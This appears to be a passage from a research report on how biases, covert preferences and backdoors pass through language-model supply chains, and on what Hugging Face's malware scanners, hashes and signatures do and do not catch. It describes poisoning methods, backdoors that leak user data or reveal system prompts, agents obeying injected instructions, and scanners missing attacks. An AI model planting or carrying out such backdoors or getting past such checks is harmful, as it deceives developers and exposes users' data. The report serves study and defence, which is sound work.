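Stories raised the score by an average of 25.2 points in Llama, 19.5 in Mistral and 16.4 in OLMo. The largest rise was 46.3 points in Llama, for a stereotype of Muslims as dangerous. Code raised the score less, by an average of 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points respectively. Mathematics did not change it meaningfully, perhaps because a problem with a fixed answer leaves a writer little freedom. The change was also specific to the targeted group, since Llama's scores for other religious groups fell by an average of 3 points after training aimed at the stereotype of Muslims.

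The main figures somewhat overstate the typical effect, because each is the highest value reached at any point in training. Llama's average rise from code, for instance, was 13.2 points after three passes through the data and 4.5 after six. But the bias also appeared when the models wrote freely. The share of Llama's answers that an AI judge rated as biased rose by 26 to 62 percentage points, depending on the stereotype. Data leaning toward the opposite of each stereotype changed that share by less than 5 points. This difference supports the view that such data mostly strengthen associations a model already has.

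Cho and colleagues also argue that ordinary tests would not reveal the tampering, because scores for reasoning and programming changed by roughly a tenth of a percentage point or less. These changes are surprisingly small, since on GSM8K, a test with 1,319 questions, a tenth of a point is about one answer. If the table gives fractions rather than percentage points, some scores fell by 10 points or more, and a careful developer might well notice.

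The source of the data also made a large difference. Data written by a model from Mistral's own family raised its average bias score by 19.3 points, while data from Llama raised it by 6.6. For OLMo the figures were 13.5 and −2.7, so the Llama data slightly reduced its bias. A developer who picks a dataset from a hub without knowing which model wrote it is more likely to get data from a different family, which generally has a weaker effect. Some stereotypes still transferred strongly between families. The paper reports a rise of 23.17 points for the religious stereotype in Mistral, but it gives the same number for the much larger Qwen3-32B, so one of them may be a copying error.

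In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that covert preferences passed between model families in nearly all the combinations they tried, and that none of 11 defenses applied to the data reliably removed them. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigation of the data found subtle traces of the preferences, which people and language models can often identify. Those traces are a likely reason why these preferences passed between families when the ones in Cloud and colleagues' number lists did not.

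### Partial success at screening

If a stereotype leaves a statistical skew in a dataset, a screener can look for it. Cho and colleagues measured whether a model assigned higher probability to a dataset's responses when first given a statement of the stereotype, and compared the result with those for 20 neutral statements of the same form. The method flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It flagged all six datasets with the religious stereotype, five of six on race, three of six on social class and one of six on gender. The biases that transferred most strongly were also the easiest to detect, so the datasets it missed tended to be the less harmful ones.

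This is a useful result, but the screener had two advantages that a hub would lack. First, each dataset was screened by a model from the family that had generated it, because a model from another family raised false alarms on neutral data. Second, the stereotype to test for was known in advance, and a hub without that knowledge would have to test for many. The threshold allows a false alarm in up to 0.5% of tests on clean data, so 100 independent tests of a clean dataset would have up to about a 39% chance of producing at least one. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the biased datasets.

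### Number or share of poisoned examples

A dataset's influence also depends on how much other data a developer mixes with it, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that backdoors depend on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data. They trained models from scratch with a backdoor that produced gibberish after a trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoned text made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents.

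They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. A backdoor that made Llama comply with harmful requests depended on the number of poisoned examples, and adding more clean ones made little difference. Further training on only clean data did gradually weaken a third backdoor, which switched the model's language.

Draganov and colleagues found the reverse for covert preferences. In their experiments, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, a 40% share in both cases.

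These findings need not conflict, because the planted behaviors are different. Ordinary text doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, so clean examples don't train the model to change its response to the trigger. A constant preference affects ordinary answers, so every clean example with a normal answer trains the model away from it. Neither team tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the hobbyist in the Alder example could weaken the refund tendency by mixing in other conversations, but could not rely on that to remove a backdoor.

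The figure of 250 documents applies to behavior that depends on a trigger, so it does not mean that 250 web pages could change what a model says about a war or a government in every conversation. A network such as Pravda, which republishes political claims, wants an effect that needs no trigger, and its pages would have to compete with everything else written on the same subject.

### What the laboratory settings leave out

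Most of these teachers had extreme traits. The teacher in the owl experiment was instructed to think about owls all the time, whereas Alder discourages refunds only slightly more often than an ordinary model would. Tang and colleagues found that a teacher's preference predicts well how much it passes on, although teachers with similar preferences could still pass on very different amounts. A slight tendency would presumably transfer less, perhaps too little to measure, but none of these experiments was designed to find the weakest trait that can transfer.

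The traits tested are also simple. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for research on more complex traits. A favorite animal is a single preference that a tester can check with one question. To favor a supplier only when a rival's product is similar in price, a student would also have to learn the condition. Dubiński and colleagues have begun to test harder cases in *Beyond Owls* (2026). According to the paper's title, learned capabilities and backdoors can transfer. Testers can also underestimate what a student has learned if they only ask for its favorite animal. Feng and colleagues found students that did not name the animal when asked for a favorite but mentioned it in stories and everyday answers.

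In most of the experiments, every training example came from the same biased teacher. Developers usually combine data from several sources, and the results on preferences suggest that mixing sources would weaken a constant tendency. Most of the students were small by current standards, from 160 million to about 14 billion parameters, though Qwen3-32B and the GPT models were exceptions. The researchers tested the students soon after the fine-tuning that carried the trait, but a model on a hub may go through several more rounds of training before anyone uses it in a product.

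The experimenters also knew which model had written the data and what trait to look for. None of these studies searched datasets already on a hub for hidden traits. The strength of transfer depends heavily on whether teacher and student share a base model, but a dataset's page may not name the teacher. Without that information, a developer cannot tell whether to expect the 35-point rise that Tang and colleagues found within one model or the 1-point rise between unrelated ones.

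## Experiments on tendencies that survive further training

A derivative can also inherit a tendency directly through its parameters. How far a tendency spreads this way depends mainly on whether it survives one round of clean fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning on untampered data. Researchers test this by planting a behavior in a model, training the model further and checking whether the behavior remains. They mostly plant backdoors, which are easy to score. The success rate is how often the model shows the planted behavior when the input contains the trigger.

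### PoisonGPT and Sleeper Agents

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin altered a model so that it gave a false answer about the Moon landing. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a test concerning toxic language, differed from the original model's by only 0.1%, and they concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. ToxiGen doesn't cover the Moon landing, though, so the result shows that the edit did little other damage, and a test of historical facts might still have exposed it. The demonstration is often cited as a warning about derivatives, but Huynh and Hardouin did not fine-tune the altered model, so their work doesn't show whether models derived from it would have repeated the false answer.

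In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. They then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, reinforcement learning (in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring ones more likely), and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behavior and trains the model against them. None reliably removed the backdoor, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognizing the exact trigger, so inputs that only resembled the trigger no longer exposed the behavior.

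*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also points out that *Sleeper Agents* does not estimate how many published models are malicious. The further training in *Sleeper Agents* was safety training, whereas most people who fine-tune a model from a hub want to make it better at a task.

### A replication with mixed results

Other researchers had trouble building backdoors as durable as those in *Sleeper Agents*, so *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* replicated the original set-up as closely as possible, using Meta's Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. It made five models that repeated a hostile phrase whenever the trigger appeared, then tried to train the behavior out.

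Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the other four. The team then used pirate-voiced answers to the same kind of questions. This eliminated the backdoor behavior in all three 70-billion-parameter models and mostly eliminated it in one of the two smaller ones. The other smaller model kept its backdoor after both kinds of fine-tuning, even when the team retrained all of its parameters.

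Some of the successes were temporary. When the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, which suggests that the pirate training had suppressed it without removing it. In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in clean training and returned later, so a developer who tested the model in between would have thought it was clean.

Souly and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* as evidence that backdoors are more likely to persist in large models, but the most durable backdoor in the replication was in a small one. The replication team considers this weak evidence, since other attempts with small models produced fragile backdoors, and *Sleeper Agents* compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. The team concludes that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than people had assumed, which seems fair. But this doesn't show that clean training is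 a dependable cure, because the usual kind of fine-tuning failed on four of the five models.

### Agents fine-tuned on clean tasks

An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made agents send a user's private information to an outside server. They then fine-tuned the agents on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would.

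The experiments used two benchmarks to test whether a backdoor survives further training on clean data. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline. The agents, Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, had learned the backdoor from shop conversations. After further training on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 90%. In WebArena, an agent completes tasks on websites. The agents there had 7 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on a clean version of the dataset that had carried the backdoor. The backdoor's success rate stayed at 100%. The agents at first became better at their intended tasks, which would have reassured a developer who watched only task performance.

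The τ-Bench experiment is a limited test of clean fine-tuning because only 70 of the clean examples were airline conversations, and the rest were general exercises in using tools. The researchers measured persistence on 25 airline tasks, each run three times. The WebArena agents, however, kept the backdoor even after training on highly relevant clean data. Both experiments started from heavily poisoned models, so the backdoor might persist less if an attacker had less influence over the original training.

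Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues ran three rounds of it on 200 clean shop tasks, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model that had been poisoned more lightly. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the backdoor's success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. They explain that the reward depended only on completing the task, which an agent can do while leaking data. But penalizing leaks might not have changed much, because the trigger never appeared during this training and the agent would have been unlikely to leak anything without it.

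Boisvert and colleagues also tried *Watch the Weights*, a check that compares a fine-tuned model's parameters with those of its base, identifies the main directions of change and flags any input that activates them unusually strongly. It caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all of the harmless WebArena ones, so it did little better than flagging every task. They attribute the false alarms to the examples they used to define normal activity, which differed from the test tasks. A developer with better-matched examples might get fewer false alarms.

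#### Backdoors that faded

A year later, a study of coding agents found much less persistence. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a credential-stealing backdoor in three Qwen coding models, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 clean records of agents fixing software bugs. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. Reinforcement learning on 1,600 further tasks left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

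In a variant where the trigger came as early as possible in the agent's work, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 inputs, so chance could easily produce that difference. Planting the backdoor also badly damaged this model, which solved 101 of 300 test problems before the tampering and only 20 after it. A developer who compared the two versions would surely notice the drop.

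Part of the gap between these results and those in *Malice in Agentland* may come from how the researchers counted successes. Zhan and colleagues generated one response to each triggered input. Boisvert and colleagues counted a success if the agent leaked data at any point in a task, which may have given it several chances. If an agent met the trigger ten times in a task and had an independent 20% chance of responding each time, it would leak data in 89% of tasks. The figures from Zhan and colleagues are also for a backdoor that nobody had tried to make durable, so they do not set an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

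In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a planted behavior partly survived fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The behavior made a model reveal its system prompt when triggered. After the model was fine-tuned to sort news articles by subject, it still revealed the prompt in about 40% of triggered cases. It classified 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so the problem could not be detected from its accuracy on the new task.

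#### Behavior planted before any fine-tuning

Someone could also plant a behavior much earlier, in the web text that a base model learns from. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on FineWeb, a public collection of such text. They first added poisoned documents or substituted them for some of the original text, so that these documents made up at most 0.1% of the total. They then turned each model into an agent by clean fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning.

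With one trigger, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command in response to 92.7% of test requests, and the smaller agents did so for 51.9% and 13.1%. With another trigger, the three rates were only 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%. Models trained without the poison, a stronger control than most of these studies have, never ran the command.

However, Hu and colleagues tried each request 32 times and counted a success if the agent ran the command even once. If every request were equally susceptible, 92.7% would correspond to a rate *p* per attempt given by

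1 − (1 − *p*)³² = 0.927

which makes *p* about 8%. An attacker with many opportunities might still find this quite sufficient, but it should not be compared directly with a success rate from single attempts.

The base models rarely showed the behavior before fine-tuning because they had not yet learned the format of a conversation. The backdoor appeared once clean fine-tuning taught them that format. The later stages barely affected it, with the 4-billion-parameter model's rate going from 92.0% after fine-tuning to 91.3% and then 92.7%. A hub that tested only the base model could therefore miss a behavior that appears in models trained from it.

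#### Overwriting one backdoor with another

A developer who does not know a backdoor's trigger can't train directly against it. One proposed remedy is to plant a second, known backdoor in the hope of overwriting the first, then train that one out. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this in 115 experiments with one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of cases. In the others, the original behavior survived fully or partly, or the old trigger began to set off the new behavior. (The paper's counts of these outcomes, 15, 10 and 19, fit its percentages only for a total of 100, so it may have left out runs in which the second backdoor did not take hold.)

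Training out the second backdoor then removed nearly all the backdoors that had survived. A backdoor counted as erased if its success rate was 5% or lower, and the model's internal activity still showed traces of the original trigger. This later training was also very different from what an ordinary developer does, so 56% is not an estimate of how often normal fine-tuning removes a backdoor.

### Adapters, merging and compression

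Adapters, which leave the original parameters unchanged, might disturb an inherited behavior less than full fine-tuning does. The replication of *Sleeper Agents* gives some support for this. In the 8-billion-parameter model with the most persistent backdoor, full fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more than an adapter did, though neither removed it. But adapters stopped the behavior in the 70-billion-parameter models, so a backdoor can stop working even when the original parameters are unchanged.

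An attacker can also use an adapter to plant a backdoor. The replication team examined three backdoored models made by other people, one of them with an adapter. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability, but three models are too few to show that backdoors planted with adapters are generally easy to remove.

Some of the more worrying results come from merging models, but they involve backdoors designed for merging. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), researchers fine-tuned merged models on 100 clean examples from each of three tasks and then pruned them (deleted some of their parameters). Neither step lowered the backdoor's success rate. However, this was very little fine-tuning compared with the thousands of examples that Zhan and colleagues used.

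*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studied a backdoor that lies dormant in one parent model and becomes active in the merged model. Pruning the parent before the merge weakened the backdoor. Fine-tuning the parent activated it early without removing it, and it then passed into the merged model. Treatment after merging was less reliable, and with one common merging method the backdoor's success rate stayed above 80%. Anyone merging models would therefore need to test the parents and the result separately. These experiments do not show what happens to an ordinary tendency that enters a merge by accident, which averaging with other parents might well dilute.

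Uploaders to hubs compress models more often by quantization than by pruning, and results for one do not carry over to the other. Pruning can delete parameters that a backdoor depends on, whereas quantization only rounds them. A strong tendency would therefore probably survive quantization, while a weak one might become slightly stronger or weaker, but this is an inference from how quantization works, not a measurement.

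### A compromised image generator

A backdoor can also pass through generated data, at least in images. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion models, which create images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, in *Data-Chain Backdoor*. They tampered with one so that its pictures of one kind of object, such as airplanes, contained a faint pattern. The pictures looked normal and had correct labels. They then trained new image classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated pictures, and added the pattern to real photographs of other things.

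On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the classifiers mistook 63% to 99.6% of these photographs for the chosen class, depending on the pattern. When the generator had learned from a mixture of marked and unmarked pictures, the rates fell to between 14% and 76%. With larger images, the rates were 67% and 52%. A simple attempt to plant a pattern by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, a popular open generator, had a rate of 2.5%, but more elaborate attempts reached 46.5% and 63.7%.

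The tampering did not make the generator less useful. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained with the compromised generator's pictures were about 94% accurate on normal images, compared with 94.5% with a clean generator and 93.8% with no generated pictures. The main tables don't include an attack rate for the clean-generator classifiers, so they don't show how many of the patterned photographs an untampered classifier also gets wrong.

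This result may not carry over to language models, because the classifier is trained on some pictures that contain the pattern and learns from them to connect it with a label. If someone used a backdoored language model to write 50,000 customer-service conversations, the text would probably contain neither the trigger nor the planted behavior. A student model trained on that text would have no visible example to learn from, although it might still pick something up through subliminal learning. The classifier's task is also easier, since it only has to choose one of ten labels.

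When the text does contain both the trigger and the response, a language model can learn the connection. In another experiment, Boisvert and colleagues exposed a teacher agent to tampered tool results and web pages as it collected training data for a student. The teacher sometimes obeyed the instructions hidden there, and those sessions went into the data. After training on it, the student obeyed the same instructions in 100% of customer-service tasks, up from 17%, and in 92% of web tasks, up from 41%.

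### The results compared

The success rates below come from different behaviors and scoring methods, so the changes within each row mean more than the differences between rows.

| Study | Parent | Change made | Planted behavior before and after | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* | Five Llama models | Fine-tuning on ordinary answers | 100% before; mostly gone in one model, still present in four | Tests of general ability |
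| *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* | The same five models | Fine-tuning on pirate answers | 100% before; gone or mostly gone in four | Tests of general ability |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Customer-service agents | Up to 5,000 clean examples | Above 90% before and after | Task success |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Web agents | Clean version of the original data | 100% before and after | Task success |
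| Zhan and colleagues | Three coding agents | Clean fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 100% before; 8%, 20% and 7% after fine-tuning; 7%, 20% and 8% at the end | No activations on 100 matching inputs without the trigger |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Model that reveals its system prompt | Fine-tuning on news classification | Fell to about 40% | Accuracy of a model with a clean base |
| Hu and colleagues | 4-billion-parameter model with poisoned web text | Clean preference training and reinforcement learning | 92.0% before, 92.7% after (any success in 32 attempts) | No activations in unpoisoned models |
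| Huang and colleagues | 8-billion-parameter agent | Fine-tuning on a second backdoor | About 100% before; 5% or less in about 56% of runs | No activations without the trigger at the start |
| *Merge Hijacking* | Merged models | 300 clean examples, then pruning | No decrease | Accuracy on normal tasks |
| Lu and colleagues | Image generator | New classifier trained partly on its images | 63% to 99.6% in the classifier | Accuracy with a clean generator |

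### What persistence seems to depend on

More clean training generally weakens a backdoor, but not at a predictable speed. Souly and colleagues used clean training to weaken several language-switching backdoors, all of which worked almost every time at first. The backdoors faded at different rates, and one that dropped faster than another early on was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Zhan and colleagues found that extra fine-tuning on the same clean data could reduce what remained of the backdoor in their 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it.

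Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, pirate training at a high learning rate stopped the behavior in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. The high rates that worked best also made the models noticeably worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. A developer who wants to preserve a good base model will therefore usually choose a lower rate, which makes a backdoor more likely to survive.

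Relevance probably matters because training can only correct behavior it reaches. The replication team suspects that pirate training worked because it changed how the model answered everything, including inputs with the trigger. Huang and colleagues similarly found that the original behavior never survived intact when the second backdoor's trigger was of the same general type as the first one's, such as another location or another language. The WebArena agents are the clearest counterexample. Clean data from exactly the right setting had no effect on their backdoor, but data can be about the right subject without including the situation that sets off the behavior.

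These experiments don't give a single value for *s*, the chance that a tendency survives a round of fine-tuning. It could be close to 1 for some backdoors and much lower for others. The value also depends on what counts as survival. Even if a backdoor works only 7% of the time, someone who knows the trigger and can use it 50 times has about a 97% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

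Unlike a backdoor, a constant tendency such as Alder's habit of discouraging refunds can't be triggered at will, so if fine-tuning weakens it by nine tenths, it does roughly a tenth of the harm. It should also fade faster, because ordinary clean data can train against it. This fits the earlier results on Qwen3, which became more truthful about censored topics after fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples. The high persistence in these experiments is therefore better evidence about backdoors than about the milder, constant tendencies that researchers have found in released models.

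## What hubs scan and what provenance records prove

Since a tendency in a model's weights can survive fine-tuning, the best time to catch it would be when someone first uploads the model. Hugging Face scans every upload for harmful code, but not for behavioral tendencies. Provenance records let users check where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it, but they are more useful for tracing a bad model than for recognizing one.

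### What happens to an upload

Each time someone saves a change to a repository, Hugging Face scans the repository's files with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a badge then marks files as "ok" or "infected". A file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. If any file looks unsafe, the site shows a warning, but someone who downloads models through a program may never see it.

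ClamAV originally did not detect attacks in pickle, the older Python file format that can run code when opened. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, announced that it has since updated the program and agreed to use it to scan every public file on the Hub.

Hugging Face has a separate check for pickle files. Some instructions in these files import a function from software on the user's computer, and others call that function. An ordinary model may need such calls to rebuild its layers, but an attacker can use the same instructions to call a function that runs commands. The check reads the instructions without running them, displays the functions that the file would import and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face warns in *Pickle Scanning* that this is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgment to the user.

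Three outside companies add their own scan results. JFrog and Protect AI scan model files, and VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs, also covers datasets and related files. The scanners apply different standards. JFrog tries to work out what any code in a model does because, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, such code "is not always malicious". Protect AI treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever its purpose. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* therefore cautions that a "Dangerous" label on Hugging Face does not mean that JFrog's own product found the model malicious.

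Other hubs seem to scan less than Hugging Face does. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) compared five hubs as of October 2025 and found documented automated scanning only on Hugging Face. OpenMMLab, a small collection of computer vision models, had people review each contribution instead. ModelScope, OpenCSG and PyTorch Hub documented neither.

### What a safer file format changes

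Hugging Face developed the safetensors format because opening a pickle file can run code supplied by the uploader. A safetensors file contains the model's parameters and a short description of how they are arranged, but no code to run. In a post about its work with the security company Wiz, Hugging Face recommends safetensors and advises against using pickle files in products.

Changing a model's file format doesn't change what the model has learned. If the laboratory in the invented chain converted Alder from pickle to safetensors, every parameter would keep its value, and Alder would discourage refunds as often as before. The GGUF format also avoids pickle's problem, but a GGUF file contains a chat template, which the attackers in November 2026 used to change their models' output.

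Most popular new models no longer use pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were less than a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%). Some of these files came from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

These repositories contained 9,544 pickle-based files. Hugging Face had labeled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", while 685 had no valid scan result. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found all of them harmless. Most were fine-tuned image-recognition models that called an ordinary Python function an attacker could also misuse. The 685 files without a valid scan result were harmless too.

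### Datasets, templates and custom code

The checks cover some parts of a download much better than others. For each part, the table lists what the documented checks examine and what could get past them.

| Part of the download | What the checks examine | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle model files | Known malware, imported functions, suspicious code | Well-disguised code; learned behavior |
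| Safetensors model files | Known malware | Learned behavior |
| Datasets | Known malware; pickle instructions, if there are any | Text that teaches a tendency |
| Chat templates | Known malware; in some formats, code that would run | Instructions to the model in ordinary language |
| Custom program code | Known malware | New or carefully written malicious code |

A dataset can pass every scan and still train a model to behave badly, because the harm is in the meaning or statistics of the text. For example, an antivirus program would find nothing in a file of customer-service conversations that discourage refunds.

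The security pages listed in Hugging Face's documentation cover malware, pickle files, leaked passwords and keys, and the Protect AI and JFrog scanners. None is specifically about chat templates. JFrog's own product scans GGUF files, but it checks for models that run code as they load. A template that adds a sentence about refunds runs no harmful code. An outside researcher found the five malicious templates in November.

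Some publishers ship custom code with unusual models that standard software can't run. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. It normally runs only if the user turns on a setting to trust the repository. The researchers ran ClamAV and three model scanners on the repositories, and none reported anything in the custom code that could run during loading. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, since the tools mainly inspect model files.

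Bandit, a general tool for finding risky patterns in Python code, flagged 7.7% of the same repositories. Most of its warnings were about minor weaknesses, such as poor error handling, so that figure does not measure the rate of malicious code either.

Moderators can remove what scanners miss. Hugging Face cited its content policy when it disabled the five November models, so the policy evidently covers attempts to install malware. It is less clear how the policy applies to a model's behavior, because the company has removed uncensored models inconsistently. Moderators can't act on a hidden disposition until someone finds it and persuades them that it is harmful.

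### False alarms and misses

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 1, 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories. It found 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. If each of these models had its own repository, 3.7% of the scanned repositories contained a model with issues.

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, found far fewer confirmed cases. Their tool, ModelShield, loads and runs a model while recording which files it opens, which programs it starts and which servers it contacts. They tested 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, about one in 2,600. They describe only two as real-world malware. They found none among another 40,000 models from ModelScope and the data science site Kaggle.

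Because real attacks are rare, even a fairly accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms. Ali and Case checked 10,000 of the models with four scanners that inspect files without running them. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, and a manual check found that only eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models would have raised about 500 false alarms on the same set.

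Scanners can be compared more closely on two test collections whose files are already known to be harmless or malicious. PickleBall has 252 harmless and 84 malicious files. PickleBench, which Qin and colleagues built partly from PickleBall, has 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Qin and colleagues calculated each scanner's error rates only on the files it could analyze. ModelScan could analyze 79% of the files.

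| Scanner | False alarms, PickleBall | Misses, PickleBall | False alarms, PickleBench | Misses, PickleBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan, used by Hugging Face | 6.3% | 6.0% | 28.7% | 0% |
| ModelScan | 6.3% | 10.7% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| ModelAudit | 36.1% | 2.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fickling | 100% | 97.6% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| ModelShield | 0% | 44.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Not tested | Not tested | 0.7% | 0% |

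PickleScan's false-alarm rate is more than four times as high on PickleBench, so the rate depends heavily on which harmless models are in the test. The two results for Fickling's misses contradict each other, presumably because the teams ran the tool or read its output differently.

ModelShield's high miss rate overstates how much harm it let through, because 23 of the 37 files it missed did nothing harmful when run, often because their makers only meant to print a message as a demonstration. DITTO traces what a pickle file would do and asks a language model whether those actions make sense for rebuilding a model. It did very well in its creators' own test, but when they replaced the language model with GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files.

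JFrog (2025), which sells a competing product, complained of a "staggering rate of false positives" in existing scanners, and these tests support that complaint. Trail of Bits, which makes Fickling, says in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that users have "little to no protection" against malicious files on hubs. That seems too pessimistic for known types of pickle attack, most of which PickleScan detects.

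Less common formats are a bigger problem. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) uploaded working attacks on six newly discovered software flaws, with Hugging Face's permission, weeks after the flaws became public. The site labeled three of the attacks "Unsafe", never finished scanning one, and labeled "Safe" the two that were in a format none of its scanners supported. It also gave the "Unsafe" label to two harmless models with a custom layer that did nothing.

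A wrong "Safe" label can do harm because people rely on it. Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners. The survey was small, but it suggests that many users would think "Safe" means the model is safe, when it means only that no scanner found anything.

All these tests check for attacks on the user's computer. Even ModelShield, which runs the model, monitors only for suspicious activity on the computer, and a learned tendency may not cause any.

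### Flaws in the software that loads models

A safeguard can also fail because of a mistake in the program that opens the file. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators and similar models, has roughly seven million downloads a month and asks for the user's permission before running a repository's custom code. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported that Zafran Security had found ways for a malicious repository to run code without that permission. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so the check could miss code that the library then loaded.

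Zafran reported the first flaws to Hugging Face on March 19, 2026. On May 1, Hugging Face released version 0.38.0, which moved the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran also found a similar flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models, and says Hugging Face has acknowledged it.

The six flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found were in Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, a tool for sharing simpler models. Both had advertised protections against harmful code, and both avoided pickle in their newer formats. But they still had to turn a written description of a model into working program objects, and an attacker could write a description that produced something dangerous. Keras has a setting called safe_mode that is meant to block unsafe models, but Google's security team told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security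 boundary".

The developers fixed all six, but the fixes help only people who install them. Digregorio and colleagues found that versions of Keras from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases.

### Hashes and pinned versions

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit code, and changing a single parameter in a model changes the code completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a downloaded file's hash matches the published one, the user has the same file the publisher had. The match doesn't show that the publisher's file was any good, and an attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash can make them match.

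Pinning a version makes software load one exact revision of a repository instead of whatever is there now. In November 2026, anyone who had pinned an early revision of a Mir2k model would have avoided its later, malicious chat template, but would still have had the dormant trojan in the file. Pinning should also stop software from accepting a new model under a deleted account's old name, because the new repository would not contain the pinned revision.

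Many developers don't pin their downloads to a fixed revision. In the custom code on Hugging Face, Siddiq and colleagues counted 3,803 Bandit warnings about unsafe downloads from the Hub, a category that covers unpinned downloads. This was the most common warning of medium severity. However, a pinned model doesn't receive corrections, and pinning preserves any tendency that was there from the start.

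### Signatures

A digital signature connects a file to a person or organization. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a public key. A program uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file.

Hugging Face lets users sign each change they make to a repository. In *Pickle Scanning*, the company says a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety, though it is "pretty safe" to trust the file if you know and trust the signer. That may be reasonable for malware, which an honest publisher would not knowingly include, but it is less reasonable for a hidden disposition that the publisher may not know about. The hobbyist who made Birch-Service could sign it in good faith and still pass on Alder's refund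 habit.

Signatures are more useful when someone breaks into an account. An intruder with a stolen access token, such as those the AI agents found in July 2026, could upload a file but not sign it without the owner's private key. This helps only if users check the signatures. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) noted that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the site to show which signatures were valid.

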